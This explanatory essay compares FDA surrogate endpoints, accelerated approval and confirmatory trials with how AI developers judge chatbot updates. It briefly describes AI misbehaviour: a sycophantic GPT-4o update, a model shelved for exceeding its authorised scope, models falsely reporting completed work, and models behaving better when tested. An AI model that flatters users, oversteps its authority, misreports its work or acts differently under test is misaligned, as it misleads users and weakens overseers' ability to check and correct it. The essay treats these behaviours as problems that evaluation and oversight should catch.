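The top grade isn't always secure either. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope* says the FDA's table lists over 200 surrogates without giving the strength of evidence for any of them. It cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA did for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, says nobody has set out how a surrogate moves from "reasonably likely" to "validated". Its example is the rate at which the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. Treatment effects on this rate are very strongly linked to effects on kidney failure, but the FDA has accepted it only in some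 settings. Cancer trials widely use progression-free survival, even though its record is weaker.

AI developers have no public equivalent of these grades. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it treats its offline tests as a proxy for how useful a model is, but didn't say how good a proxy each test is. Grading would take fairly little effort, and a measure could have different grades for different uses. Thumbs votes might be well supported as a measure of which of two replies users prefer, but only a candidate measure of whether an update is good for them.

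### Accelerated approval

The FDA set up accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the HIV epidemic. People with AIDS couldn't wait until enough deaths had occurred in trials to show whether a drug extended life, but its effect on CD4 counts or viral load showed up within months. Several of the drugs in the combinations that made HIV survivable from 1996 reached patients this way. Relying on these markers was risky, since CD4 counts had misled researchers about some earlier treatments, but the risk was worth taking for people with few other options.

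FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) sets out the conditions for accelerated approval. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to check whether the drug has the predicted effect on survival, serious illness or another outcome that matters to patients. If such a trial isn't feasible, the company shouldn't seek accelerated approval.

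Early approval and a confirmatory trial are more valuable together than either alone. In a hypothetical example, a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a new drug has a 70% chance of cutting deaths by a quarter and a 30% chance of raising them by a quarter.

| Policy | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| Withhold the drug until a trial reports | 0 |
| Approve it now, before the trial reports | 1,000 |
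| Use it only if the trial shows that it works | 1,750 |

While the trial is running, early approval saves an average of 1,000 lives a year. Once the results are in, doctors can stop using the drug if it proves harmful, which saves another 750 lives a year on average. Each year of delay in the confirmatory trial therefore leads to an average of 750 more deaths, even though approving the drug was the right decision. If the chance of benefit were below 50%, early approval would cause more deaths than it prevented on average.

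Few chatbot updates would qualify for accelerated approval. The previous version is usually still available, so most users lose little by waiting a month. An update that fixes a dangerous fault is an exception. Delaying OpenAI's October 2025 update, which improved replies to people in mental distress, would arguably have done harm.

### Late and failed confirmatory trials

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Craven (2022), in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, adds that four were more than five years late.

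News reports often say that a third of accelerated approvals have overdue confirmatory trials. It is a third of the 104 approvals with unfinished trials, or about 13% of all 278. But the 13% leaves out trials that finished late, and some of the unfinished trials weren't due yet, so companies probably miss their deadlines more often than that.

Managed Healthcare Executive's *One Third of Accelerated Approvals Have Delayed Confirmatory Trials* reports that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials, an average of about $250 million a year per drug. Some trials were late because companies were slow to start them. An NPR investigation, reported in MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023), found that 42% of outstanding confirmatory studies had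 taken more than a year to begin or hadn't begun. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctors also have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

Bevacizumab shows that an approval based on a surrogate can be reversed. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression. Confirmatory trials then found no effect on survival, and the FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011, though doctors could still use the drug for other cancers. The Institute for Progress notes that the surrogate, progression-free survival, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

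According to the Institute for Progress, cancer drugs usually stay on the market even when later studies find no gain in survival. Some of these drugs may still help. Control patients often receive the new drug after their cancer progresses, which can hide a gain in survival, and a longer time without progression may itself benefit patients. But patients can't tell whether their drug is one of those that help.

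Sometimes the FDA's mistake was accepting the surrogate. In 2021 it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the FDA's own statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the main trials. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned in protest. After the FDA's safeguard failed, Medicare provided another by limiting coverage of drugs in this class to patients in approved studies. Aducanumab, which had a list price of $56,000 a year, eventually left the market.

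Eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won approval in 2016 after a small trial found a slight increase in a muscle protein. The FDA's advisers and scientific staff had recommended against approval. The agency later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the Federation wrote its memo, no completed study had confirmed that any of them helped patients. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports that the inspector general's later review singled out aducanumab and eteplirsen.

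### The 2022 law

At the end of 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial start before a drug receives accelerated approval. Under long-standing regulations, these trials were already supposed to be under way by then. But if a company met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no", the FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay told a conference covered by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

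The law also requires the FDA to set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date, by the date of approval. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the information. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), Congress didn't give the agency everything it had asked for, but the FDA can now use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, if the trial fails to confirm a benefit, if other evidence shows that the drug isn't safe or effective, or if the company promotes it with false or misleading material.

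The early signs were good. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* (2024) counted 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, and only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no confirmatory study under way or completed. The law can't be the only reason, because it took effect just days before the year began and companies must have planned many of these trials earlier.

OpenAI had no comparable duty when it released its April 2025 update. It had no deadline for finding out how the update affected people, and nobody outside the company could withdraw it. A developer could imitate a confirmatory trial by keeping a random group of users on the old version for some months after a release, much like the audit experiments Schultzberg proposes. It would commit in advance to publishing the comparison.

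OpenAI adopted something like the warning on a drug's label when it promised to explain the known limitations of updates, even small ones, when announcing them.

### Deaths as a safety check

A confirmatory trial may take years, so the FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) also recommends that every randomised cancer trial assess survival for signs of harm, even if its main outcome is a surrogate.

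In the BELLINI trial, three surrogates improved while survival got worse. The trial added the drug venetoclax to standard treatment for advanced multiple myeloma. *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, an account of a 2025 workshop held by the American Association for Cancer Research and the FDA, reports that patients on venetoclax were more likely to respond, less likely to have minimal residual disease, and went significantly longer without progression than patients on placebo. But significantly more of them died, and the FDA suspended further enrolment.

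In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance supporting the use of minimal residual disease for accelerated approval in myeloma, as Mishra (2026) reported in *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval*. The decision is defensible if companies also track deaths, because the surrogate is then needed only as evidence that a drug is promising.

A trial that counts deaths needs enough of them to rule out harm. Suppose it finds the same death rate in two equal groups. With 100 deaths in total, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.48, so the drug could still be raising the death rate by almost half. With 400 deaths, the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.22. The FDA therefore asks companies to choose a threshold for harm in advance and plan for enough deaths to rule out harm above it.

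Companies should count deaths from every cause, including deaths after patients stop the drug or switch to another. Excluding deaths that seem unrelated to treatment could hide unexpected harms. The FDA also doesn't let a company use a good result in one subgroup to rescue a failed trial, but a bad result in one subgroup can be enough to raise a safety concern.

The FDA rejected ivonescimab for a type of lung cancer partly because the drug delayed progression only modestly compared with its added toxicity and showed no statistically significant gain in survival. BioSpace's opinion article *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that the company had submitted survival analyses devised after the planned test fell short, which the FDA treated as exploratory. The agency also doubted that the results applied to American patients, because 93% of the progression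 events occurred in China.

An AI developer could do the same with a few serious harms. In every A/B test, whatever its main measure, the developer could count false reports of completed work or users who show signs of psychosis. Small numbers would be a bigger problem here. At the rate OpenAI estimated for possible signs of psychosis or mania, a test with 10,000 users in each group would probably include only about seven cases per group, so finding no increase would be almost no evidence of safety.

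### Cardiovascular trials for diabetes drugs

The FDA made a similar demand of companies developing diabetes drugs after rosiglitazone, which lowered blood sugar but appeared to raise the risk of heart attack. From 2008, they had to show before approval that a new drug didn't raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 80% or more. If the results didn't also rule out a 30% increase, they had to run a larger trial after approval.

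The two thresholds let the FDA approve a diabetes drug based on its effect on blood sugar while evidence on cardiovascular safety accumulated. If a drug doesn't raise cardiovascular risk, a company needs about 120 major cardiovascular events in its trials to have a 90% chance of excluding an 80% increase in risk, and about 610 to exclude a 30% increase.

Some of the cardiovascular trials that the FDA required for new diabetes drugs found benefits that blood sugar results would not have predicted. In one, empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38%, though other drugs that lowered blood sugar by similar amounts had no such effect. In 2020, after the trials had found no rise in heart attacks or strokes, the FDA proposed ending the requirement.

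A developer could set a similar limit for updates trained on user ratings. If 2% of replies misreport what the system did and an update doesn't change that rate, auditors would need about 16,500 replies from each version to have a 90% chance of ruling out a rise to 2.5%. An audit of this size could also show that an update made the system more honest.

### Who can stop a trial

The FDA recommends that an independent data monitoring committee review the interim results on deaths. CAST ended its test of encainide and flecainide after its monitoring board saw that more patients were dying on the drugs. A committee's charter should state in advance which results would lead it to act. The people running the trial shouldn't see each group's results during the trial, and the statisticians who prepare them should preferably come from outside the company.

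If the committee reviews the data early, fewer patients take a harmful drug, but a handful of deaths can make a good drug look dangerous. The FDA advises companies to schedule reviews by the number of deaths rather than by the calendar, so that each review has a known amount of evidence.

In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers filled part of the role of an independent committee, but they worked for the company and could not stop the release. OpenAI also used outside testers for its most advanced models, but its account of the launch process includes no veto for them. The staff who compared the versions could see the ratings, and the company had a commercial interest in users coming back. An independent committee for a large A/B test would need access to the harm counts, a written rule for stopping the test, and the authority to make OpenAI follow it.

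### OpenAI's promises after April 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

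These were sensible changes, particularly the promise to act on evidence that can't be put into numbers. The volunteer phase is the weakest substitute for a trial. People who sign up to test new models are unlikely to resemble ordinary users, and OpenAI can't measure a treatment effect unless it also assigns some of them to the old version. But volunteers may spot a fault that nobody thought to measure, as users did with HH.

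The evidence that OpenAI kept its promises is mixed. It trained and tested GPT-5 against a sycophancy score, but it also brought back GPT-4o at paying customers' request, even though that model had scored much worse. In doing so, OpenAI put user demand ahead of a behaviour score, though restoring an old model isn't a launch and users' attachment to a model is a real interest.

Outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's main promise, that behaviour problems can block a launch, because OpenAI set no thresholds. Almost any launch is compatible with that promise, and the public may never learn of a model that OpenAI holds back for bad behaviour. By contrast, anyone can see when a company misses the completion date for a confirmatory trial.

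### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

One such decision became public in September 2026, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, OpenAI held back the release because of how the model behaved, not what users thought of it.

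This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, but weaker evidence that they would stop a sycophantic one. A model that exceeds its authority can do obvious damage to other people's systems, so a company has strong reasons to delay it even if it would tolerate a little flattery.

The internal tests are also surrogates. The true outcome is how the model would behave when people gave it real work. The tests could overstate problems if they are harsher than ordinary use, or understate them if the model behaves better in a test than outside one. Validating the tests would require comparing many models' results with their later conduct, which isn't possible for a shelved model.

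Even so, it can be reasonable to block a release on a test that isn't good enough to approve one. Blocking delays the release, but the developer can change the model and retest it, whereas approving a model on a misleading test exposes everyone to the harm. The FDA treats drugs similarly. BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC* reports that in September 2026 the companies withdrew their application for a lung cancer drug after the FDA found the data insufficient, even though tumours had shrunk in 48.2% of patients. The agency had earlier paused a larger trial of the drug because of deaths from lung disease. That trial has since resumed and could support a new application.

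### What stricter proof costs

Delay can also kill people. In the invented example above, withholding the drug for a three-year trial would cause an expected 3,000 deaths. The Duke meeting's experts warn that measuring the clinical benefit of some preventive treatments could take decades of follow-up.

Longer trials also discourage companies from developing drugs, partly because they use up years of patent protection. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. Even a few months matter to companies, which routinely pay over $100 million for a voucher that shortens the FDA's review by four to six months.

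Validating a surrogate is slow, as it was for bone density, and only four other surrogates are in the same FDA programme. Surrogates that the FDA accepted years ago face much less scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists proposes reviewing the listed surrogates every year and dropping those that fail, which would require stricter proof where doing so delays new drugs least.

*FDA Draft Guidance Could Change Designs of Future Oncology Clinical Trials*, a commentary in *Targeted Oncology*, supports the FDA's aim but predicts that counting deaths in every cancer trial would raise costs, make recruitment harder and slow results.

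In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one good trial, instead of two, would be the default for approving a drug, according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026). Companies would add "confirmative evidence", which could come from animals or from studies of the drug's mechanism. Such evidence is much weaker than a confirmatory trial, and CAST showed that a persuasive mechanism can mislead. By July those leaders had left. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) reports that the revised guidance still allows approval on one trial with supporting evidence, but doesn't make that the default.

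For AI developers, the harm done by requiring stricter proof depends on which version people use in the meantime. A month's delay to an update that makes a good chatbot slightly more pleasant does very little harm. But each month of further tests on GPT-5 would have left people using GPT-4o, a worse model. A developer therefore has to compare the new version's likely faults with those of the version it would replace.
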